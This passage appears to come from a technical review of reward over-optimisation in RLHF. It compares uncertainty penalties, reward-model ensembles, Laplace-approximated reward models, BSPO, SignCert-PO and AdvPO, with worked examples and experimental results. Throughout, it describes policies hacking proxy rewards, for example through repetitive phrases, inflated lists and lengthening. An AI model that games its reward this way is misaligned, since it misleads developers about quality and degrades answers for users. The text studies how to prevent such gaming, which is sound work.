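If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, multiplying by e^(−r/β) lowers the mean by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence of this shift is σ²/(2β²), for which the adversary pays σ²/(2β). The total is μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β), or

μ − σ²/(2β)

In the general formula, when β is very large, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the result is close to the mean. When β is very small, the lowest reward dominates the average. With k reward models, the result is at most β · log k above the lowest reward, which is a gap of at most 0.16 for five models and β = 0.1. A normal distribution has no lowest reward, so the result falls without limit as β approaches zero.

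Take a response with μ = 2 and σ = 1. At β = 1, the adversary lowers the mean to 1, and adding its penalty of 0.5 gives a pessimistic reward of 1.5. At β = 0.1, the adversary lowers the mean to −8, and adding its penalty of 5 gives a pessimistic reward of −3. Training would then favour a response certain to score −2.9, even though under a normal distribution the first response has only about one chance in 3.5 million of scoring below −3. This much caution depends on the shape of the extreme lower tail, about which a handful of reward models provides no evidence.

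Being more cautious when β is small makes some sense, because a weak KL penalty leaves more room to exploit errors. In the opening example, if the flawed responses have a standard deviation of 1 and the others have none, the pessimistic reward of the flawed responses at β = 0.2 is −1, and the average true reward rises from −0.10 to 0.94. The policy can now move a long way towards the good responses. But it would also have stopped producing any excellent responses with the same uncertainty as the flawed ones.

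The same mathematics can also give a bonus for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues show that one Bayesian reading of the RLHF objective leads to β · log E[e^(r/β)], which is μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution. If p were correct for every response, using the mean would maximise the expected true reward, so the case for pessimism rests on the estimates being wrong or on bad outcomes mattering more than good ones. For heavy-tailed p, where the pessimistic formula may give minus infinity, Hahami and colleagues suggest a measure such as the average of the worst outcomes. In the example with μ = 2 and σ = 1, the worst 10% of outcomes average about 0.2, whatever β is.

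### Errors that the reward models share

An ensemble supplies the spread that these formulas need, and averaging its scores also removes some of the error. Suppose that each reward model's score is

true reward + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is an independent error of model i. If b is 1 and the independent errors have a standard deviation of 1, one model's typical error is 1.41. The average of five models has a typical error of 1.10, and the average of 100 has 1.005. Neither averaging nor an uncertainty penalty corrects b, because the models all agree on it.

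Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an optimised policy, assuming that the reward models are independent draws from one training process and have bounded scores. As the number of models n grows, the policy's expected true reward converges, at a rate of 1/√n, to that of a policy optimised against the average reward the process would produce. This is the ideal result if that average equals the true reward. But if the average contains a shared bias, adding models brings the policy closer to one that exploits the bias.

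The rate provides little practical guidance because the constant multiplying it can be as large as e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest reward. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion. The paper also did not test ensembles, but the direction of the result is hard to dispute, and tests with human preferences have confirmed that reward models share errors.

### Poor responses overrated, good ones underrated

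Scarce data can mislead a reward model in either direction. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the loss for that comparison keeps falling as the third response's score rises, so a reward model trained to convergence scores it infinitely higher than the best response.

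The opposite error is equally likely. If the rarely compared response is better by the same margin, it loses its only comparison 27% of the time, and its score then falls without limit. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study both errors in methods that train directly on preferences. They call the error Type I when a poor response looks good and Type II when a good response looks poor.

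For each type they construct a problem with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1, in which DPO and several variants fail with a probability of about 10%. In the Type I case, the trained policy ends up more than 0.15 below the best achievable one, even though the best response is well represented in the data. In the Type II case, the reference policy is already the best achievable, and training makes it more than 0.1 worse. Staying close to the reference doesn't reliably help, and one of the failing methods uses a chi-squared penalty. (Guarantees for that method assume that the preference data come from the reference policy, which these examples do not.)

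Pessimism addresses the first failure, but it can make the second worse. Suppose that the reference policy gives a good response with a true reward of 2 80% of the time, and an acceptable one with a true reward of 1 the other 20%. The reward model has little data on the good response and estimates its reward as 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. It estimates the acceptable one correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At β = 0.5:

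| Policy | Chance of the good response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 1.80 |
| Optimised on the mean score | 60% | 1.60 |
| Optimised on μ − σ²/(2β) | 17% | 1.17 |

The estimate was already too low, and the penalty lowers it again.

Rashidinejad and Tian reach the same conclusion about their own pessimistic method, POWER. With a suitable setting it finds the best achievable policy in the Type I case, but in the Type II case it still loses more than 0.2. They therefore add dynamic labels. During training, the label of each comparison moves towards a value at which the comparison no longer changes the model. For rarely compared pairs this happens before the model has learned much, so its preference stays near where it started. For frequently compared pairs the model learns the preference in the data. An uncertainty penalty would lower a response's standing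 when data are scarce, whereas dynamic labels leave it unchanged. The result for rarely compared pairs is therefore only as good as the reference policy's initial preferences.

Adding dynamic labels to POWER raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, by about 2 to 4 points in four settings. The combination is therefore useful, but these results don't show that underrated responses account for the gain.

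### What pessimistic estimation guarantees

Another line of theory builds pessimism into the reward estimate. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, as usual, and then form a confidence set of all reward models whose parameters are close to the fitted ones. The set extends further in parameter directions that few comparisons test. They rate each policy by the lowest expected reward that any model in the set gives it, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

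They prove that, in a problem with four possible responses, acting on the ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however large the number of comparisons n. The pessimistic version's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, that rewards are bounded, and that the comparisons adequately cover the responses of a good policy. Nobody can compute the confidence set exactly for a neural network, and they recommend approximations, including keeping the policy close to the reference.

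The bound on rewards matters because, without it, a single misleading label can push an estimate towards infinity, and subtracting a finite penalty won't bring it back. Zhu and colleagues ran a simulation without such a bound in 2024 and found that the pessimistic estimator still over-optimised, although they used only one random seed.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, drop the assumption of known features. They optimise the policy against an adversarial reward model, chosen to fit the comparisons while giving the policy as low a reward as possible relative to a baseline. Under some conditions on the set of reward models, this is equivalent to DPO plus an imitation loss, which trains the policy to give high probability to the preferred responses in the dataset. The imitation loss counteracts DPO's tendency to move probability to responses that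 nobody has judged. A developer can therefore apply this kind of pessimism without estimating uncertainty.

The guarantee still requires that the true reward be among the reward models considered, that rewards have a known maximum R, and that the data cover the policy one hopes to match. It also contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 for R = 5. None of these methods corrects mistakes that annotators share.

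### Reducing the risk of ending up worse

Another approach is to choose the update least likely to do harm. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) defines risk as the probability that the optimised policy's true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. It assumes that the update is small and that reward estimates are normally distributed around the true reward. Under these assumptions, the safest update is found by penalising changes to a response's probability more heavily when its reward is more uncertain.

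In practice they replace each reward R by

(R − c) / σ²

where c is an average of the prompt's rewards that gives more weight to certain ones. Division by the variance shrinks an uncertain response's influence in both directions. Unlike a subtracted penalty, it doesn't assume that an uncertain response is bad, so it should do less damage to good responses that the reward model underrates.

Simulations with 100 possible responses support the distinction. The ordinary update made the policy worse 19% of the time, and the uncertainty-weighted update 7%. Subtracting a penalty made it worse 20% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 33% with λ = 1. When reward estimates are centred on the true reward, high variance does not indicate low quality, so a strong penalty mostly steers the policy towards low-variance responses. However, the simulations were designed to satisfy the theory's assumption of no shared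 bias. If the reward models make the same error, the variance is small and the mistaken score gets more influence.

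## Simulated tests of uncertainty penalties and restrictions

Researchers have tested the pessimistic rules in simulations with a gold model, because theory alone can't show whether real networks' uncertainty estimates are large where their errors are large.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues ran the first such test of reward model ensembles. Their policy was a 1.4B language model, and their gold model was a 7B reward model trained on human preferences. The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers then trained five proxy reward models on these labels, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. In a second version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

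For best-of-N, they drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which allows about 8.4 nats of optimisation. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 hours of GPU time. At the largest N, the ensemble achieved a gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The uncertainty penalty and the worst-score rule showed no over-optimisation with either kind of label. Averaging the five scores also avoided it with clean labels, but with noisy labels the gold reward eventually fell.

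The percentages cover all three rules, so much of the gain may come from averaging rather than pessimism. They also describe the end of the search, when a single proxy is most likely to be over-optimised. A developer who stopped when the true reward peaked under a single proxy would gain less from an ensemble.

In PPO, the two pessimistic rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold reward. The clearest practical benefit in the study is that penalising uncertain rewards allowed the KL penalty to be 20 times weaker.

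Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the proxies disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of the proxies' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimised the mean, but only to about 1.2 times with an uncertainty penalty. The penalty therefore kept the policy near responses on which the proxies agreed. All five proxies had learned from the same noisy labels and differed only in their random seeds, so they might have disagreed too little for the penalty to work.

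The gains persisted with more training data and with proxy reward models of up to 1.3B parameters, nearly the size of the policy. Four proxies did about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse. Most reasonable penalty strengths gave similar results. Coste and colleagues consider fine-tuning several reward models to take relatively little compute, because using a larger reward model instead would require a larger pretrained network.

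### Uncertainty from one trained model

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used one reward model instead of several and estimated how firmly the training data determined its weights. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and learns a much smaller set of additional weights. They then used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the trained value of each additional weight with a normal distribution around that value.

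The width of that distribution depends on the curvature of the loss. If a small change in a weight would make the model fit the comparisons much worse, the data determine the weight well and the distribution is narrow. If the fit would hardly change, many values are plausible and the distribution is wide. (A prior assumption about the weights keeps it from becoming infinitely wide.) To get from the weights to a score, Yang and colleagues treat the score as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. This gives

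variance of the reward = gᵀΣg

where g lists how fast the score changes with each weight, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights.

Suppose a reward model has two weights, which vary independently with variances of 0.01 and 1. If a response's score changes by 2 points per unit of the first weight and doesn't depend on the second, its variance is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. If it depends only on the second weight, at the same rate, its variance is 4. A score is uncertain when it depends on weights that the comparisons left undetermined. Like distance from the training data, this variance may not reveal a bias that the model learned from the comparisons.

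Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of either this variance or its square root, the standard deviation. Unlike the variance, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores, so doubling every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

The test closely followed that of Coste and colleagues, with a 1.4B policy, a 7B gold model, a 70-million-parameter proxy and up to 12,500 samples. With no penalty, the gold reward fell at large N. Both penalties improved the results considerably, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, especially at smaller N. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single unpenalised proxy, so the Laplace approximation is an alternative to an ensemble where training several models would take too much compute. It still adds computation, since scoring a response also requires the gradient g.

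The two methods can work together. With n reward models, Yang and colleagues average the scores and, assuming that the models' errors are independent, calculate the variance of the average as

(1/n²) · (sum of the models' Laplace variances)

If five models each have a variance of 1, the formula gives 0.2, whether they all score a response 2 or one scores it 6 and the others score it 1. The formula therefore ignores disagreement between the models. Its uncertainty estimate also shrinks as models are added, which is wrong if the models share errors.

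The penalties were tested only on best-of-N, and RLHF can produce much stranger text. In an example from Yang and colleagues, taken from a run without a penalty, the language model was asked for a company that gives back to the community and produced phrases such as "quality and quality and ensure quality". The proxy scored the response 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

### Restricting generation to supported tokens

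*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts generation more directly. Its method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), checks every token the policy generates against the reward model's training data and trains the policy to avoid tokens outside that data.

The check uses a reward model with two outputs, a score and a next-token prediction. Dai and colleagues keep the next-token output from the pretrained network and train the network both to rank the responses in the comparison data and to predict their text. The next-token output then estimates how likely each token would be in that data, given the prompt and the preceding text. A token counts as unsupported if this estimate is below 1 in 10,000, and a response counts as unsupported if it contains any such token.

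Dai and colleagues tested whether this identifies unreliable scores, using responses from three ordinary PPO runs. They paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the proxy and gold model preferred the same one. For supported responses, the two models agreed 72% to 76% of the time, about as often as on held-out data. For unsupported responses, they agreed only 58% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so some of the gap may reflect other changes in the later responses.

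BSPO modifies PPO's critic, which predicts the reward after each token. After an unsupported token, the critic learns to predict a fixed value of −15, chosen to be lower than any real score. After other tokens, it learns as usual.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write token A or token B. A is supported and leads to an average score of 2. B is unsupported, but the reward model overrates responses that contain it and gives them 6. In ordinary PPO, the expected score is 4, so A has an advantage of −2 and B has +2, and training favours B. With exact values under BSPO, B is worth −15 and the expected score is −6.5, so A has an advantage of +8.5 and B has −8.5. Once the policy stops writing B, the expected score rises to 2, the same as if B had never been an option.

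The last step distinguishes BSPO from a penalty on the whole response, which can also lower the reward of familiar responses. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values and updates, the policy keeps improving until it has the highest proxy reward of any policy that uses only supported tokens. For such a policy, the values of supported tokens are the same as in ordinary training. But BSPO does not protect against a reward model that overrates a response made entirely of supported tokens.

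In the main experiments, the policy had 7B parameters, the gold model 8B, and the proxies 774M, 1.1B and 2.7B. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with one, a method that holds the proxy reward at a preset level, and ensembles of four reward models that used either the uncertainty penalty or the lowest score. The proxy reward rose under every method, but the gold reward eventually fell under most of the alternatives. Under BSPO, the gold reward kept rising and reached the highest level of any method at all three proxy sizes. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low under BSPO and rose sharply when the other methods over-optimised.

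BSPO also moved further from the reference policy without losing gold reward than PPO with a KL penalty could. This supports the argument that distance from the reference policy is a poor guide to where a reward model is reliable, since some distant responses resemble the reward model's training data and some nearby ones do not.

The ensembles did worse here than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Dai and colleagues suggest that the reward models may have overrated the same out-of-distribution responses. Responses grew almost to the maximum length under ordinary PPO and the ensemble penalty. They were shorter under the worst-score rule, and BSPO produced responses of intermediate length without explicit length control.

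A smaller test replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as judge and used a 7B reward model. It gave these win rates against the initial model:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The pattern is the same as with the gold model, though two checkpoints per method show each curve only roughly. BSPO also kept improving when Dai and colleagues reversed 15% of the labels, and when they used a smaller dataset on which the other methods over-optimised earlier.

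The cut-off for unsupported tokens could vary between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million without much effect. A cut-off of 1 in 1,000 slowed improvement, probably because it excluded acceptable tokens. A cut-off of 1 in 10 million also slowed it, probably because too many unfamiliar tokens got through. The extra output adds little computation, but training it requires the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues also warn that, for unfamiliar prompts, there may be no response that the reward model can judge reliably.

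### Weighting updates by the robustness of their sign

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces SignCert-PO, a method that needs neither extra reward models nor the training data. It starts from Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO in which the advantage is a response's reward minus the group's average, with no division by the standard deviation. SignCert-PO measures how easily the sign of the advantage could change, which would reverse the direction of the update.

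Each score is a weighted sum w · h of the response's features h. If h̄ is the group's average feature list, the advantage is A = w · (h − h̄). Changing the weights by a total distance of at most ε can change A by at most ε‖h − h̄‖, where ‖h − h̄‖ is the distance between the response's features and the average. The smallest change that could reverse the sign is therefore

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which gives the worst value the advantage could have after a change of size ε. With ε = 0.4, a response with an advantage of 1 and features 2 away from the average has Δ = 1/2 = 0.5, and its advantage shrinks to 0.2. A response with an advantage of 3 and features 10 away from the average has Δ = 3/10 = 0.3, and its advantage becomes −1, so training discourages it.

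The same formula can make training discourage responses that the reward model rates slightly above average. For example, an advantage of 0.2 with a feature distance of 2 becomes −0.6. This affects many responses, because Ono and colleagues choose ε so that the advantage changes sign for a set fraction q of each batch. In their main experiment with the smallest policy, q was 0.4.

They tested SignCert-PO on summarisation and on general instructions, using policies from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The gold model was an 8B reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The alternatives included their own implementations of BSPO and of AdvPO, a 2024 method that estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last-layer features. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat the dataset's reference response:

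| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
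| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, and its largest lead was with the smallest model. With the 3B policies, its lead over AdvPO was small enough to be due to chance. SignCert-PO took no longer per training step than Dr.GRPO, while BSPO took 25% to 32% longer and AdvPO about 50% longer.

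The poor results of the older methods are at least as informative, because they show that the success of ensemble penalties in one simulation did not carry over to another. In the first column, the ensemble penalty left the policy worse than before RLHF, and larger reward models did not help. One of the policy's summaries began "Don't know how to let her down. Help. Help help help." Differences between the studies might explain the result. Ono and colleagues used three reward models and penalised the standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues mostly used five and penalised the variance. The two studies also used different training algorithms.

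BSPO had the best result in one setting but did worse than plain Dr.GRPO on summaries with both larger policies. These are single runs of a reimplementation, so they are weak evidence against the original. However, one response does suggest a real limitation. Asked for Colorado's most iconic locations, the policy listed Denver and Colorado several times. Once a phrase starts repeating, a next-token predictor often assigns high probability to more repetition, so each token can look familiar even when the response as a whole does not.

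The gap between 21% and 60% in the first column also overstates the benefit of SignCert-PO. Dr.GRPO's average peaked at 55.8% during training before declining, so stopping at that point would have recovered most of the difference. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Its main benefit was keeping most of its gains without anyone having to choose when to stop training.

Only part of the benefit comes from measuring uncertainty. When Ono and colleagues weighted responses only by the size of the advantage, ignoring the responses' features, the win rate was 54.3%. This rule uses no information about which responses are unfamiliar, but it accounted for about 33 of the 39 points gained over Dr.GRPO. The features contributed the remaining 6 or so.

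SignCert-PO still depends on a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the new weighting. SignCert-PO also worked when the reward model was retrained during RLHF to keep up with the changing policy. Retraining alone raised Dr.GRPO's win rate to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%. Ono and colleagues ran each of these tests only once.

The method is sensitive to q. With Pythia 1B, q = 0.1 gave about 20%, no better than Dr.GRPO, and q = 0.4 gave 60%. With Qwen 1.5B, q = 0.1 was the best setting and q = 0.5 scored about 12 points lower. With the largest set of comparisons, 2.3 million, Dr.GRPO won 64% and SignCert-PO won at most 56% at any q. These last results come from single runs with an overfitted proxy, but they show that the weighting can make results worse.

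### A reliability filter outside language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses a reliability filter that gives a reward less weight when the networks in an ensemble give different estimates of an action's value (epistemic uncertainty) or when annotators disagree about how to rate the action (aleatoric uncertainty). Singha tested the filter in small grid worlds and on simulated walking and hopping robots, but not on language models.

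The filter reduced reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6% compared with nine baselines, which included PPO and an ensemble method without the filter. It also kept safety violations near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the annotations. The filter requires an ensemble of value networks and several ratings of each action, but preference datasets for language models often have only one label per comparison. The tests also used simulated annotators.

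The ensemble also differs from those in the language model experiments because its members predict the future reward of an action and all learn from the same proxy reward. If the proxy consistently overrates an action that the agent has tried many times, the networks can all agree on the wrong value. Only disagreement among annotators could then reveal the error. Singha assumes that larger reward errors come with greater uncertainty of one kind or the other, so the method offers little protection where that assumption fails.

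### What agreement with a gold model establishes

In these language model simulations, the proxies learn from the gold model's choices, so their errors come from too little data, a smaller or less capable network, or randomly reversed labels. If a method keeps the gold reward from falling, this shows that it can limit the exploitation of such errors. Researchers can also repeat a run with one part changed to find out which part of a method is responsible, as Ono and colleagues did by removing the features from their weighting.

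The size of a gain is less certain, because researchers often use the gold model to choose the settings. Coste and colleagues picked the KL coefficient for their main PPO comparison by final performance. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate on the same prompts used for evaluation. A developer has no gold model, and would have to choose q or the penalty strength using human judgements or another imperfect measure. The results therefore describe well-tuned methods, which is a particular concern where a poor setting removes the whole benefit.

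The ranking of methods may be more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Ono and colleagues had a third model, Gemma 3 27B, judge their Pythia 1B summaries. SignCert-PO's win rate fell from 60.0% to 43.7% and Dr.GRPO's from 21.0% to 13.3%, but all five methods kept their order. This makes it unlikely that SignCert-PO did well only by exploiting a quirk of one gold model. However, a judge is most likely to make mistakes on strange responses, which heavily optimised policies produce more often.

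The simulations also favour uncertainty methods because the gold model leaves out misjudgements that humans share. Separately trained reward models tend to disagree when data is scarce or labels contain random noise, but shared misjudgements do not cause such disagreement, so an ensemble cannot use it to detect them.

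## Tests with human preference data and independent judges

With human preference data there is no gold model, so researchers usually judge the optimised responses with a second language model, and occasionally with people. Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, using ensembles of reward models on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without adding unsupported claims.

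They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all start from the same pretrained network, as in Coste and colleagues' simulation, while each member of a pretraining ensemble starts from a different one.

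Two models judged the responses. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, which correctly predicted 79.5% of held-out labels for Reddit summaries, compared with 71.4% for the 3B models. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. It compared each pair of responses 16 times, eight in each order, and the majority of its verdicts decided the result.

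### Agreement on familiar responses only

The 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on the responses that best-of-N selected. With 3B reward models and 64 summaries per post, selection raised the average score by 2.21 when measured by the reward model that made the selection, by 1.96 when measured by reward models with the same pretraining, and by only 1.68 when measured by those with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under a differently pretrained reward model, and a check using a reward model with the same pretraining would have revealed less than half of this excess.

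Two reward models with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining. RLHF increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. An ensemble can therefore detect some errors that ordinary accuracy tests miss, and it detects more of them if its members were pretrained separately.

### What the ensembles gained

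The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the T5 judge scored the selected response higher than a response from the reference policy. Each selected response was chosen from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers.

| Score used for selection | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 3B | Assistant answers, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 70.0 | 87.3 | 80.5 |
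| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 70.3 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Pretraining ensemble, worst score | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

For summaries, pretraining the largest reward models separately more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble. Pessimism did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest reward models, and it did about 2 points worse on assistant answers. These results support averaging several reward models more strongly than penalising their disagreement. The tests also involved little optimisation, since best-of-64 moves at most 3.2 nats from the reference policy.

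RLHF optimised the reward much further and did cause over-optimisation. On Reddit summaries with 220M reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 cut the T5 judge's average score from −0.46 to −1.78 when training used one reward model. With the mean of a pretraining ensemble, the score fell from −0.34 to −0.82. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave a slightly worse final score of −0.96. With 770M reward models, the score still fell a little with a single model, from 1.51 to 1.43, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with the pretraining ensemble. The ensemble's final score was also better than the 1.73 from one 3B reward model, which has roughly as many parameters as the five smaller ones combined.

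For RLHF, PaLM 2 compared only policies trained with 3B reward models. Their win rates fell more at high KL divergence under PaLM 2 than under the T5 judge. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was checking, so it probably shared some of their errors. For best-of-N, the two judges gave broadly similar results, although PaLM 2's ratings showed no significant difference between the kinds of ensemble on assistant answers.

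### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the policies had learned to write, using 770M reward models. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists. After RLHF, lists made up roughly 50% of the answers from the policy trained on the pretraining ensemble, and from policies trained on three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. This makes it easy to score well on factual accuracy, because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

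The summaries show how optimisation can amplify a slight preference, because the ones annotators preferred were only a little longer than the ones they rejected. The lists are harder to explain because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Perhaps the reward models associated lists with some other quality that annotators liked. A list or a longer summary isn't always worse, and the study did not measure how much harm each change did. But the policies had moved far from the preference data, and the ensemble did not prevent this.

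Reward models can agree far from their training data if they extrapolate similar trends. Suppose five reward models are trained on summaries of 20 to 40 words, where each extra word is worth about 0.05 points. Their estimates of this slope will differ slightly, say with a standard deviation of 0.005. If each model extends its own trend, a summary x words beyond that range gains 0.05x points on average, while the standard deviation of the scores grows by only 0.005x. Subtracting the standard deviation still leaves a reward of 0.045 points for each extra word. Subtracting half the variance discourages extra length only once a summary is more than 2,000 words beyond the range.

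True quality may have stopped improving at 50 words. The spread of the slopes depends on how well the data determine the trend within their range, not on whether the trend continues beyond it. All five reward models extend the trend because they have similar architectures and the same training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimated it far from the training data. They expect other estimates that ignore distance from the training data to fail in the same way. Adding members would not help, because a larger ensemble only converges on the bias they share.

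These findings are much less favourable than Coste and colleagues' simulated ones. A likely reason is that a gold model's labels leave out the misjudgements that people share. The training procedures also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each KL coefficient, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the reward during training, when a policy may not yet have fully exploited the reward model. Ensemble diversity can't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues used the less diverse kind of ensemble.

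### AdvPO: one worst case for the whole policy

If ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the data, measuring distance from the data is an obvious alternative. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* does this with a single reward model. The features e that its final layer uses come largely from pretraining on a vast range of text, but the weights on them come only from the preference data, so the researchers treat the weights as the main source of error. Their estimate is

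uncertainty = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where M summarises the features of all the training responses and b sets the size of a confidence region around the learned weights. The proof that this estimate bounds the reward error assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an additional constant in the bound.

One weakness of M is that it is computed from individual responses, although the labels only give information about differences within a pair. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the labels provide no information about the value of politeness, but politeness still counts as well covered under M.

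The method, AdvPO, does not subtract this uncertainty from each score. It looks for the one set of weights in the confidence region that makes the policy look worst relative to some reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the dataset, and trains the policy against those weights. This amounts to subtracting

b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where g is the average of the policy's features minus the average of the reference responses' features. By the triangle inequality, this is never larger than the average of separate penalties on each response's own difference from the reference.

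Suppose the weight on formality could be wrong by up to 1 point per unit. One response is a unit more formal than the reference and another is a unit less formal. Separate penalties subtract 1 point from each. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because any error in the weight that makes one score too high makes the other too low. If both responses are a unit more formal, either method subtracts 1 point from each. AdvPO therefore mainly penalises a policy that drifts in one poorly understood direction, such as towards ever longer answers.

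The researchers prove that this is less pessimistic for a given confidence region. The benefit comes from ignoring errors that would cancel out, not from the milder penalty itself, which a developer could also get by lowering the coefficient on separate penalties. Ignoring those errors requires the same weights to be right for every prompt. If formality is valuable in legal advice and harmful in a birthday message, the errors may not cancel.

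For the test with human preferences, the researchers trained Llama 7B policies and reward models on Anthropic's assistant comparisons and on the Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the responses twice, with their order reversed. If its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives AdvPO's percentages of wins, ties and losses on 200 assistant prompts and 100 posts:

| Opponent | Assistant answers | Summaries |
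|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Separate penalties, same uncertainty estimate | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Separate penalties, ensemble of three 3B models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but on summaries much of its lead came from the reference responses. It led ordinary PPO by 57 points, but led PPO that also used reference responses by only 16. With 100 posts, a 16-point lead would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. AdvPO also led PPO with reference responses on assistant answers, where a lead of the size observed would arise by chance only slightly less often.

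The choice of checkpoint may also have favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, a measure that over-optimisation inflates. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. Ordinary PPO might therefore gain some of the same benefit from a better stopping rule. People voted only when GPT-4 was inconsistent or undecided, so nobody reviewed its verdict when it consistently preferred a response for a bad reason.

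### InfoRM and an alarm for training

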